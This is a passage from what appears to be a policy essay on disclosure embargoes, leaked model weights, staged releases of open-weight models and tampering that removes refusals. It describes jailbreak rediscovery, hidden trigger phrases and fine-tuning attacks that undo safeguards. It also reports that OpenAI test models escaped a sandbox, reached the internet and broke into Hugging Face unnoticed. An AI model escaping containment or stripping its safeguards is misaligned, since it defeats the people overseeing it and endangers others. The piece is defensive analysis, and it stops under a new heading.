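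For open-weight models, this kind of leak mainly threatens the software around the weights, such as PyTorch, whose developers also work in public. A new checkpoint is harder to read than a patch, but the Dirty Frag case suggests that attackers don't need to understand everything in an update if somebody tells them it is worth studying. A developer who rushes out a replacement checkpoint a week after the last one, without saying why, gives much the same hint as the Linux developers did in December 2017.

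### Two people finding the same flaw

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. It had been in released versions for two years when Neel Mehta of Google reported it on 1 April 2014. Within days, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon also found it and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. OpenSSL's developers had planned to publish on 9 April. When the Finnish report reached them on 7 April, they decided two discoveries in a week made waiting too risky and released the fix that day.

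The two lost days mattered mostly to organisations that had not heard about the flaw. Google, the network company Cloudflare and a few others had already patched their servers, but most of the world started patching on 7 April. Attackers took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency before it closed its online services. Keeping to the original date would have helped the agency only if somebody had used the two extra days to warn it.

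The gap between discoveries was even shorter with Dirty Frag. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat write that Kuan-Ting Chen reported one of Kim's two flaws to the kernel team nine hours after Kim did. Kim had started looking because of Copy Fail, and Chen may well have done the same. When a flaw becomes public, many researchers search the neighbouring code for similar ones, so rediscovery is probably most likely just after a related announcement.

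Jailbreaks of open-weight models should be easier to rediscover than kernel flaws. Anyone can make millions of attempts on a downloaded model without a provider noticing, and Chang and colleagues found that familiar methods often succeed. A hidden trigger phrase that is long and arbitrary is hard to find by trial and error, so secrecy is likely to last longest for this kind of flaw, where it is also most useful.

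### Copy Fail, where the warning never came

Copy Fail was another kernel flaw that gave ordinary users root, this time through the encryption code. The security company Theori found it with an AI tool that took about an hour to scan that part of the kernel. According to Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit*, Theori told the kernel security team on 23 March 2026, and the fix went into the kernel on 1 April. Nobody reported the flaw to the distributors' private list. On 29 April Theori published the flaw with a 732-byte program that exploited it.

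Accounts conflict on whether distributors had patches ready that day. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori went public, but Techzine wrote that Theori had disclosed the flaw before a fix was ready.

The distributors' own documents support Techzine on this point. A notice from Ubuntu (2026), dated 30 April, offered an update that disabled the faulty module "until kernel updates are made available". Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) says the company began its hurried round of kernel builds on 3 May. Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) lists the corrected kernels released later and notes that only the newest Ubuntu release was never vulnerable.

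CyberScoop probably confused the kernel project's fix with the distributors' packages. On the evening of publication, James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431* that the fix existed only in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. Most distributions run older kernels and copy individual fixes into them, which is called backporting. A distribution that followed the newest kernels could already have had the fix, perhaps without knowing what it was for, but Ubuntu, for one, did not have it.

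The kernel team knew how serious the flaw was. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Brian Pak of Theori as saying that the company had given the team a fully working attack and learned only later that such details don't automatically reach distributors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, could not remember the report among hundreds or thousands of others. He explained that the team's job ends when a fix reaches the main kernel, and that it announces nothing to anyone (Greg KH, 2026, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*).

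Kroah-Hartman had also argued that distributors could have noticed the flaw's severity score. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Openwall's pseudonymous founder, Solar Designer (2026), checked whether that was realistic and found that the kernel project had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday, four days before publication. Their scores ran from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail got 7.8. Nothing in the explanation suggested that anyone was about to publish an attack.

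Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn distributors directly about the few flaws that matter most, ideally a week before publication. The existing rules discourage researchers from warning distributors themselves. In March the security company Qualys had praised the distributors' review and testing of its patches, but said it would stop contacting their mailing list about kernel flaws because the list's policies differed so much from the kernel team's.

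Theori published the Copy Fail attack 28 days after the kernel was fixed, a gap twice as long as Openwall's maximum embargo. The secret held well enough, but hardly anyone used the time. On 1 May, two days after publication, CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws under attack. Ubuntu's developers started their kernel builds four days after publication.

The same could easily happen to hosts of open-weight models. A developer might repair its own service and upload a corrected checkpoint with a line in the release notes about "improved safety". A host that sees dozens of new versions a month would have no reason to install that one first. As Copy Fail showed, a developer has to tell hosts which update is urgent.

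### Whether AI-found bugs are already public

Theori's tool took about an hour to find a flaw that had been in the kernel since 2017, so others could do the same. On 28 April, the day before Copy Fail came out, Stanley asked on Openwall's public oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws that researchers find with language models.

Stanley worried that providers train new models on what customers type, so a discussion of a secret flaw could help another customer find it. He also worried that a flaw one researcher finds with a language model is easy for anyone else to find. He was "sorely tempted" to assume this about every flaw found that way and give up on embargoes for them.

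Jacob Bachmeyer thought parallel discovery was the bigger danger. In his reply to Stanley, he argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug with a model, a criminal will too, so maintainers should treat such bugs as publicly known. He saw no problem with using a model on one's own computer to write a secret patch, but said using a cloud service should count as breaking the embargo.

Greg Dahlman's reply, reported by iTnews, is a good answer to the worry about training data. Companies take far longer to train a new model than the 14 days that a Linux distributors' embargo can last, so the embargo would normally end before a model could learn the secret. The argument is weaker for Stanley's own projects, which allow up to 90 days. But many providers also promise business customers not to train on their data, so training seems a minor route for leaks.

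Dahlman also argued that language models have made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair. Shortening or abolishing embargoes doesn't change that. Publishing a flaw sooner helps only if someone can act on it sooner, for example by writing a patch or disabling a module.

The evidence for parallel discovery came from people who handle reports. Clemens Lang wrote in the thread Stanley started that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during a single embargo. Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel team saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Three weeks later, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle told Stanley that the maintainers of several internet name server programs, including BIND, also seemed to agree with him.

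Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, went furthest in rejecting embargoes. He told Stanley that he had predicted their end months earlier, and that they now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He merges fixes immediately and removes unnecessary detail from the accompanying notes. Removing detail is still a form of secrecy, though, and eight days later Trevor showed that it may hide very little.

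The kernel developers then argued about making this a rule. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public, and Kroah-Hartman agreed. Joshua Peisach objected that even if anyone could find a flaw, few people have, and announcing it brings it to a much wider audience. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, because a program contains only a finite number of bugs. Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation*, reporting about one duplicate a day over the previous week and up to two for some bugs. His own model, running on his computer, had found a recently published flaw in the kernel's networking code without a hint from him.

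These duplicates show that rediscovery is common, but the rate is unknown because Tarreau did not say how many reports arrived in total. The duplicates also come from volunteers and companies looking for credit, who often use the same tools. Criminals don't file reports, so nobody can count how many of them found the same bugs. Tarreau thinks they probably knew about some of these bugs weeks or months earlier.

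Tarreau drafted the new wording on 8 May, the day after Dirty Frag came out, and the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted it on 12 May, according to a reply from Tarreau. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds announced it on 17 May and complained of "enormous duplication" on the private security list.

The older Linux kernel documentation made an exception to private reporting for flaws that a widely available scanning tool could find. The newer version adds AI tools to that exception. Under the newer version, people who use AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. They should still keep their attack code private and give it to maintainers on request.

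Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* summed this up as a requirement to report AI-found bugs publicly, which slightly overstates the text. Under one passage, the report should go to a public list. Under another, AI assistants should address the report to the maintainers and send only the patch to the list, as Kim did with Dirty Frag. Anyone unsure whether a bug is a security bug should still report it privately, and the 7- and 14-day limits still apply to flaws that qualify for an embargo.

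Under the new rule, Theori would have reported Copy Fail publicly on 23 March but withheld its attack program. Attackers would have had at least nine days to exploit the flaw before the kernel was fixed. But distributors would have had five more weeks to prepare, and in March they could have shipped the stopgap that disabled the module. Ubuntu's users would probably have been better off. The rule works less well for a flaw with no stopgap, since users who learn of it early can do nothing about it.

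Parallel discovery is also likely for flaws in open-weight models, because researchers already use language models to search for jailbreaks automatically. Operators often have a stopgap too, as the Qwen upload showed.

### How long a secret is likely to last

A simple calculation shows why the length of an embargo matters so much. Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant rate *r* per day. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* days is

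*P*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*)

With *r* = 0.02, or about a 2 per cent chance each day that secrecy ends, the flaw stays secret for 14 days with probability 0.76 and for 90 days with probability 0.17. A 90-day embargo keeps it secret for about 42 days on average. For the other 48 days, somebody else knows about the flaw while users don't.

Nobody has measured *r*, and it surely varies. If duplicates typically arrive within five days, as some kernel developers' accounts suggest, *r* is about 0.2 per day. The probability of keeping the secret is then 0.55 over three days and 0.06 over 14 days. The rate may also jump when a new model comes out and everyone uses it to search the same code.

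But not everyone who finds a flaw is an attacker. If one finder in ten is hostile, the rate of discovery by attackers falls from *r* = 0.02 to 0.002, and the chance that no attacker finds the flaw within 90 days rises to 0.84. Much of the disagreement on oss-security is about that fraction. Tarreau and Bachmeyer assume that attackers search about as hard as researchers do, while Peisach assumes that attackers still miss most flaws.

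Insiders may also leak the secret. If 40 people know it and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^40, or 0.67. With *r* = 0.02, the overall chance of keeping the secret is about even for 14 days (0.76 × 0.67 = 0.51) and about one in nine for 90 days. The 1 per cent is probably too pessimistic for Openwall's members, who have a reputation to lose, and may be too optimistic for a hurriedly assembled list of model hosts. Such a list could also include more than the 40 people assumed here, since two dozen hosts with two people each would make 48.

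Secrecy is least likely to last for methods of misusing downloaded weights, because no fix ever ends the need for it. Even at a modest leak rate of 0.02 a day, the chance of keeping a jailbreak secret for a year is less than one in a thousand.

### Model weights that got out

Weights can also leak before a developer releases them, or when it never meant to release them. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy, and Meta decided who got one. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download the models by BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another.

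A week after that, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which let people run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but this had little effect on the BitTorrent users. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of fraud and other abuse. There is little public evidence that the leak led to serious harm. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

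LLaMA was likely to leak. If 1,000 people have a copy and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Openwall vets a small membership, whereas Meta was trying to reach as many researchers as possible, which made it hard to keep the weights secret.

The leak at Mistral, a French company, came from a smaller group. On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's own models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old model, retrained from Llama 2, and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from.

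The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer, but it did not stop anyone from using the file. Others soon converted Miqu into a format suitable for further training and merged it with other models. A takedown would probably have achieved little, and Mensch didn't demand one. He suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

Llama 3.1 405B leaked on 22 July 2024, a day before Meta released it, and again a link appeared on 4chan. The file was about 820 gigabytes. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Many cloud companies were preparing to offer the model on release day, so quite a few people outside Meta probably had access. The leak did little damage because Meta gave everyone the same weights the next day.

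All three leaks probably came from people who had some legitimate access to the files, though that is certain only for Miqu. In the software cases, outsiders worked out the secret themselves. Nobody can rediscover weights by studying public information, because reproducing them would mean repeating the training. Developers can therefore keep weights secret more easily than a jailbreak, as long as they limit who holds a copy. They can let outsiders test the model through a supervised service instead of sending them the file.

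### Why leaked weights stay dangerous

When somebody leaks a bug report, the damage depends largely on how long users must wait for the patch. The kernel bug Dirty Frag became public five days early, but machines were safe from it once they installed the new kernel. The leaked attack code still exists, but it becomes less useful as more machines update.

Leaked weights are the working model itself, not a description of a weakness in something that users can repair. Suppose a developer discovers shortly before release that its model gives useful help with biological weapons, and trains a safer checkpoint. If the earlier checkpoint has already leaked, the safer one does not stop the people who have it from using it. As Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, tracing or destroying every copy of a dangerous model is almost impossible once people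 can download it freely.

"Days lost" is a poor measure of the damage from a weight leak. Meta lost only one day when Llama 3.1 405B leaked, because it had already decided to publish exactly those weights. If Meta had been using the last week to repair a safeguard, a leak of the unrepaired weights would have defeated the whole repair, whether it came one day early or seven.

Leaked weights matter less as better models appear. There is little reason to use the original LLaMA in 2026, when far stronger models are free to download. This limits the damage from leaks of ordinary models, but if a leaked model has a dangerous ability, that ability stays just as dangerous when other models catch up.

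A leaked report about a model that people can already download does less harm. It leaves hosts' customers unprotected for at most the few days that the hosts needed to install a filter, and attackers who hold old copies would have learned of the flaw on the planned disclosure date anyway.

### Keeping many secrets in one place

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would hold working attacks on many companies' models. A large repository where developers can privately store unreleased weights might hold such attacks too. Both would be attractive targets, and an event in July 2026 showed that even a well-known AI company can have trouble keeping intruders out.

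Perrigo reports that models OpenAI was testing in a sandbox with no internet connection got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face with a previously unknown attack. OpenAI's staff had not told the models to do this and did not notice for several days. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to assist.

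Perrigo does not mention any theft of unreleased weights or vulnerability reports, so the incident is evidence of the risk rather than an example of a leak. By contrast, Mozilla, which now runs 0DIN, announced in September 2015 that an attacker had used a privileged user's account to get into its bug tracker and read 185 private reports, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla believed that the attacker had used one to attack Firefox users. Most of the severe flaws already had fixes when the attacker read about them, which limited the harm.

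A coordinator can reduce this risk by holding fewer secrets at once. It holds roughly as many as the number of new reports per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays secret. Openwall logged 139 reports in the first ten months of 2026 and kept them secret for 8.62 days on average, so on a typical day an intruder would have found about four (139 ÷ 304 × 8.62 ≈ 3.9). With 90-day embargoes, an intruder would have found about 41. By comparison, 0DIN lists 767 hidden reports.

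A short embargo does not reduce a clearinghouse's store by much if the clearinghouse keeps every jailbreak that still works on a downloaded copy. It would have to delete the working prompts once hosts have their filters, or keep them on a machine with no network connection. FLARE-AI avoids part of the problem by forwarding reports without storing them centrally, although each recipient then has a copy to protect. Unreleased weights need similar care. A developer can keep the only full copy on its own servers and wait until the day of release to upload it to Hugging Face.

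## Releasing a model in stages so that flaws are found before the weights go out

Until the weights are released, the developer of an open-weight model holds every copy and can fix flaws as easily as a hosted provider can. In a staged release, the developer uses this period to widen access in steps, for example by offering a supervised service before downloadable weights, and repairs the flaws that people find along the way. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before the model is fully open.

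A staged release is in effect an embargo held before the weights go out, which is the only time a fix can still reach everyone. Several conditions that downloaded weights fail are easy to meet before release. The developer can replace every copy with a corrected checkpoint and has no makers of derivatives to trace. If a jailbreak leaks during a preview, the developer can put a filter in front of its own service. Attackers can't study a repair by comparing the old weights with the new ones, because they never get the old ones. The difficulty is that somebody has to find the flaw, and the developer has to fix it, before the release date.

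### What each stage can find

| Stage | What people can find | What the developer can still change | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Whatever the staff think of testing, including the effects of tampering | Everything, if it can afford more training | Stolen weights stay in circulation for good |
| Outside testers using a private service | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities that take specialist knowledge to find | Weights, filters and release date | The developer can block a leaked jailbreak |
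| Supervised public service | Rare behaviour and unexpected uses | Weights, filters and release date | The developer can block a leaked jailbreak |
| Weights for selected partners | Effects of tampering, and faults that appear only on other people's systems | The public version, but not the partners' copies | The unrepaired checkpoint stays in circulation for good |
| Public weights | Anything | Its own service and future downloads | Attackers learn of unpublished flaws in copies that nobody can recall |

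The most thorough repairs are practical only early on. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who discovers at the end of a long training run that it filtered the training data badly may have to retrain the model from scratch. Few companies would do that a week before an announced release. Once a preview is under way, a developer can realistically only train the model somewhat further, add a new filter or chat template, or postpone the release.

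Rare behaviour is more likely to appear during a public preview than in a company's own tests, because the preview handles many more calls. If a behaviour occurs about once in 100,000 calls, as Qwen's upload attempt did, a company that makes 20,000 test calls has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A preview that handles a million calls would produce about ten cases, but the developer would still have to keep records and search them to find those cases.

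Testers who can use a model only through a hosted service can't test how well it withstands tampering. They can send it any prompt, but they can't train it further, edit its weights or merge it with another model, as anyone can once the weights are released. A model could therefore pass every test in a preview and lose its safeguards soon after release. Casper and colleagues write that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. The only exception they know of is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reported such tests before release.

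Giving selected partners the weights would let them test how the model responds to tampering, but every extra copy can leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Sharing the weights is safest late, when few known flaws remain, but that leaves little time to repair whatever the partners find.

A fine-tuning service avoids some of this difficulty. Testers send in training data, the developer retrains the model on its own servers, and the testers try the result without holding the weights. Companies that sell such services normally have to watch for customers who disguise harmful training data. Casper and colleagues point out that malicious users would have little reason to do this before an open release, because the developer wants to see realistic misuse and so would typically not want to restrict the data. However, testers could not use the service to edit individual weights or remove parts of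 the model, since it only allows further training.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four sizes over nine months: 124 million weights in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Outsiders could retrain the smaller versions while the largest was still private, which gave some idea of what they might later do with the largest one.

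When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it said that people found the model's text convincing, that extremist groups could fine-tune it to write propaganda, and that software for detecting its text was not accurate enough to rely on alone. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI spent the nine months studying the model rather than repairing it. Others did not have to wait for OpenAI's release, because two master's students at Brown University published a replica of the largest version in August.

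### Mistral Large 4

Mistral first offered its model through a supervised service, instead of releasing smaller models first. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights and is especially good at programming and cybersecurity. Mistral promised in its announcement to publish the weights by the end of the month. Until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the same model, attacking it to look for weaknesses, "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

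According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral also used the preview period to continue reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, and to tune the final checkpoint. Franzen gave the planned release date as 27 October, but the weights came out on 29 October, 23 days after the preview began.

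Reducing the moderation for some testers was sensible. People who download the weights don't have to install Mistral's filters, so a tester who saw only filtered answers would be examining something safer than the public would get. But testing with less moderation did not show what the model would do after tampering. *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Mistral's release announcement and mentions no test in which anyone retrained the model to remove its safeguards.

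### What changed in 23 days

Mistral's two announcements and the press coverage give figures for both versions.

| Measure | Preview | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming tasks) | 28% | 41% |
| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | 95% | 97% |
| Reproducing and patching real software bugs | 82% | 79% |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% | 48% |
| Reasoning modes | None and high | Low, medium and high |

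Most of this concerns performance. Mistral credits the extra reinforcement learning with "massive improvements" in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The results on programming tasks support this, and the new version also used 30 per cent fewer output tokens on them. The two scores that fell come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) mentions that the company had revised its tests, so the model may not have got worse. Even so, the drop makes the published figures weak evidence of progress in cybersecurity.

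The refusal rate is the only row about misuse. The exact figure for the released weights is 96.6 per cent, so the share of malicious requests that the model did not refuse fell from about 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent. This is a small improvement, equivalent to three or four more refusals in a set of 200 prompts. Mistral took the prompts from three public test sets, and a model can do well on those and still fail against the longer conversations that Chang and colleagues found so effective.

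Mistral strengthened one safeguard slightly, and there is no sign that the red-teaming led to a specific repair. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral added the low and medium modes in response. Mistral also quotes security companies that tried the model, but their comments are mostly about its usefulness. The consulting firm Booz Allen, for instance, measured how many vulnerabilities the model found in source code and at what cost. The testers may have reported serious flaws in private, and Mistral may have fixed some of them. If so, publishing even a count would have made the preview much more convincing.

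Antipov reports that Mistral noticed one potential danger, that the model might help with real attacks. While the company was monitoring requests, the model refused attempts to attack live targets. Mistral plans to keep improving the safeguards, but it had already published the weights, so later improvements will protect only its own service and people who download the model again. If Mistral thought the safeguards needed more work, it should have done more of that work during the preview.

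Mistral might reply that safeguards in downloadable weights do little to stop determined attackers, and that overly strict ones hinder defenders. It says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the test of reproducing and patching bugs because they refused the task. Mistral therefore had reason not to make its own model much more cautious. That is a fair argument about how strict the safeguards should be, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published the weights while it was still working on the safeguards.

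The extra training also made the preview a weaker test, because the public received a different checkpoint from the one that testers began with on 6 October. Training that raises one score by 13 points can also change other behaviour. Linux kernel developers avoid this problem by accepting new features for about two weeks, then only fixing problems in release candidates for six to ten weeks. Mistral could have finished its reinforcement learning first and then offered a frozen checkpoint for testing. It could at least have rerun every successful attack from the preview on the final weights, which would have taken little effort.

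Stanciuc reports that Mistral also released a compressed copy that runs on four of Nvidia's data centre chips. Many users will run this version. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, so tests of the full model don't necessarily apply to the compressed copy.

The model's licence could make later flaws easier to handle. Antipov explains that it allows commercial use and further training, but that companies selling access to the model need a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral should therefore know who its licensed hosts are, and could warn them privately before publishing details of a flaw.

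### gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI did not offer a public preview of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, but it did delay the release for safety testing. In March 2025 it announced that it planned to release the model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release in June, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he postponed it again for additional safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the weights on 5 August.

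During that period OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that assess dangerous abilities in AI models, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers read a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

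This is a better record of outside review than Mistral's, because it shows what reviewers asked for and how often OpenAI agreed. But the reviewers assessed a method and its results, which is less demanding than attacking the model themselves. OpenAI also chose the reviewers and could reject their advice. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote in its 2025 report *Beyond the binary* that the July delay might set an important precedent, but also called it a voluntary effort under OpenAI's own framework, with no external oversight. CFG wrote this before the release, and the review that OpenAI later described only partly answers the criticism.

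OpenAI gave some partners early access. It said it had worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as running the models on their own premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data. These partners probably had the weights before the public did, so they could have noticed faults that appear only after fine-tuning for legitimate uses. Testing for deliberate misuse was separate.

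Chinese developers have also offered models as online services before releasing weights, though not obviously for safety. DeepSeek put a reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website on 20 November 2024 and promised to publish open models later. It released the weights of R1 two months afterwards. DeepSeek advertised the preview mainly with scores on mathematics tests. The preview also used a smaller underlying model than R1, so two months of public use could reveal only some of the flaws in the final weights. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max as a service in January 2025 and did not publish the weights, which kept every copy under its control but gave users none of the benefits of an open-weight model.

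### Releasing part of a model, or a locked one

A developer could let people run part of the model as a stage between offering it as a service and releasing all the weights. In split deployment, the user's computer does some of the calculations and the developer's server does the rest, so the user never has all the weights. The developer can monitor use and still withdraw its part of the model.

Casper and colleagues describe two problems with split deployment. Users may be able to reconstruct the missing weights or train a substitute for them, and researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of doing so depends on the size of the model or the share of the weights that is hidden. Split deployment is also slow, because a language model generates one token at a time and the two computers have to exchange data for each one.

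Hardware locking ties a model to approved, secure chips, so a copied file won't run elsewhere. It requires specialised equipment that many users and smaller developers could not afford. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights and be the only one able to encrypt the requests that go into them. This relies on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data while it stays encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Mistral Large 4 is more than 10,000 times larger.

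Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encryption to be useful at best in niche applications. They note that none of these methods counts as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model on their own. For a developer that wants outsiders to test tampering before release, a fine-tuning service looks much more practical.

### Whether three weeks is long enough

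A preview has to leave time for repairs as well as for discovery. Suppose testers find a particular flaw at a constant rate *r* per day, the preview lasts *T* days, and the developer needs the last *d* days to repair the model and test it again. The chance of finding the flaw in time is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*r*(*T* − *d*))

With *r* = 0.02 and *d* = 10, a 23-day preview catches the flaw with probability 0.23, and a 90-day preview catches it with probability 0.80. If the flaw is easier to find, with *r* = 0.2, a 23-day preview catches it with probability 0.93. These rates are only illustrative, but a short preview will probably catch obvious flaws and miss most obscure ones.

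More testers can partly make up for a shorter preview. If twice as many people search independently, *r* doubles, which helps as much as doubling the length of the preview. But testers may all try the same familiar jailbreaks, so adding people with different skills, including some who can test retrained versions, would probably help more.

The formula also holds only if the flaw was there from the beginning. If the developer keeps training until the last week, testers have only a few days to find any flaw the new training introduces, and the developer may have no time to fix it. If Mistral froze the checkpoint earlier, the model would lose some of its improvement on programming tasks. Mistral could publish a better-performing version later, and an operator who never installed it would miss only that improvement.

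Some thorough tests will happen only after release, however long the preview lasts. LeMagIT reported on 30 October, the day after the weights came out, that the security company Orange Cyberdefense intended to test Mistral Large 4 in depth. If it finds a serious flaw, Mistral, like any other developer, will have to rely on new checkpoints and filters.

Delaying a release also makes security teams wait longer for a tool that could help them and keeps independent researchers from studying the weights. A few weeks with a frozen checkpoint may be enough for a model that is no more capable than those already available. A wait of several months makes more sense for a model with a dangerous ability that no other open-weight model has.

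### Publicity and privileged access

Previews are also good advertising. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Mistral's preview announcement used the term "open-weight" six times, while the company's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral got one round of publicity for the preview and another for the release, and could sell access in between.

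The commercial case for open weights also conflicts with the case for delaying their release. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is courting companies that worry about losing access to closed models. Nobody can cut off access to weights once they are downloaded, which also means Mistral can't withdraw a faulty checkpoint.

A preview can be useful even if the motive for it is commercial. Developers may be more willing to wait if they earn money in the meantime, and paying customers use a model in ways that testers don't think of. The motive is less informative than whether the developer reports what testers found and whether it will move the release date to fix a problem. OpenAI did both to some extent with gpt-oss. Mistral released its weights two days after the date Franzen gave, but there is no public evidence that a safety problem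 caused the delay.

Early access can also give a few organisations an unfair advantage. Mistral's chosen partners could use a less restricted version to find bugs in their own systems three weeks before everyone else had the weights. Antipov reports that Mistral is also preparing a variant for vetted corporate partners, who may use it to test their own systems or systems whose owners have explicitly agreed to the testing.

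Testers have to be selected, because giving everyone the less restricted version would defeat the purpose of the preview, but the selection could be more open. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Openwall publishes its list's members and the conditions for joining. Mistral could name testers who agree to it, publish its criteria, and reserve places for academics and small security firms. Outsiders would then have some basis for judging whether the testers were independent and had the right skills.

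### Rivals that do not wait

Staged release protects the public from a dangerous ability only if nobody else has already released it. CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 with open weights and better scores on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was as good as Opus 4 at helping with weapons. Still, CFG is right that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

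Mistral probably kept its preview short partly because of competition. In its own chart of cybersecurity scores, Mistral Large 4 scores 51 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 57 per cent. The DeepSeek version is numbered 1017, which suggests that it came out on 17 October, in the middle of Mistral's preview. If so, waiting another three months would have done little to keep these skills from attackers.

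CFG proposes common standards under which developers could release a model openly only after showing that it was safe enough. It wants government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long. This would help if the main developers accepted the same thresholds, but CFG notes that the institutes have very different priorities. A standard that only European and American companies followed would mostly delay their own models.

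What rival developers release matters much less when a flaw harms the person running the model. If, before release, Mistral removes a hidden trigger phrase or a tendency to upload files, everyone who uses its weights is safer, whatever DeepSeek has published. A developer therefore has good reason to look for such flaws in a preview even if no competitor does.

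## Whether a safeguard fixed before release survives modification

If testers find a jailbreak during a preview, the developer can fix it in every copy of the model before releasing the weights. After release, anyone can modify the weights, which can undo the fix. This hardly matters for a flaw that harms the operator, who has no reason to bring it back. But people who want to misuse the model have a reason to undo a repair that prevents misuse, and they can usually undo the most common kind.

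### Why refusals come off easily

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and picks up most of its knowledge, both wanted and unwanted. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone can therefore train the model to stop refusing quickly, because it doesn't have to learn anything new. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that capabilities acquired in pretraining are extremely hard to remove afterward.

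In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering could still bring every model to a harmfulness score above 0.74. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

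The condition about general ability matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is little use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's general test score from 59 to 18 per cent. Studies that count only refusals can therefore overstate the danger of tampering.

Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo a repair without meaning to. Developers could publish the tests they used to check each repair so that anyone who modifies the model can rerun them.

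### Training a model to resist tampering

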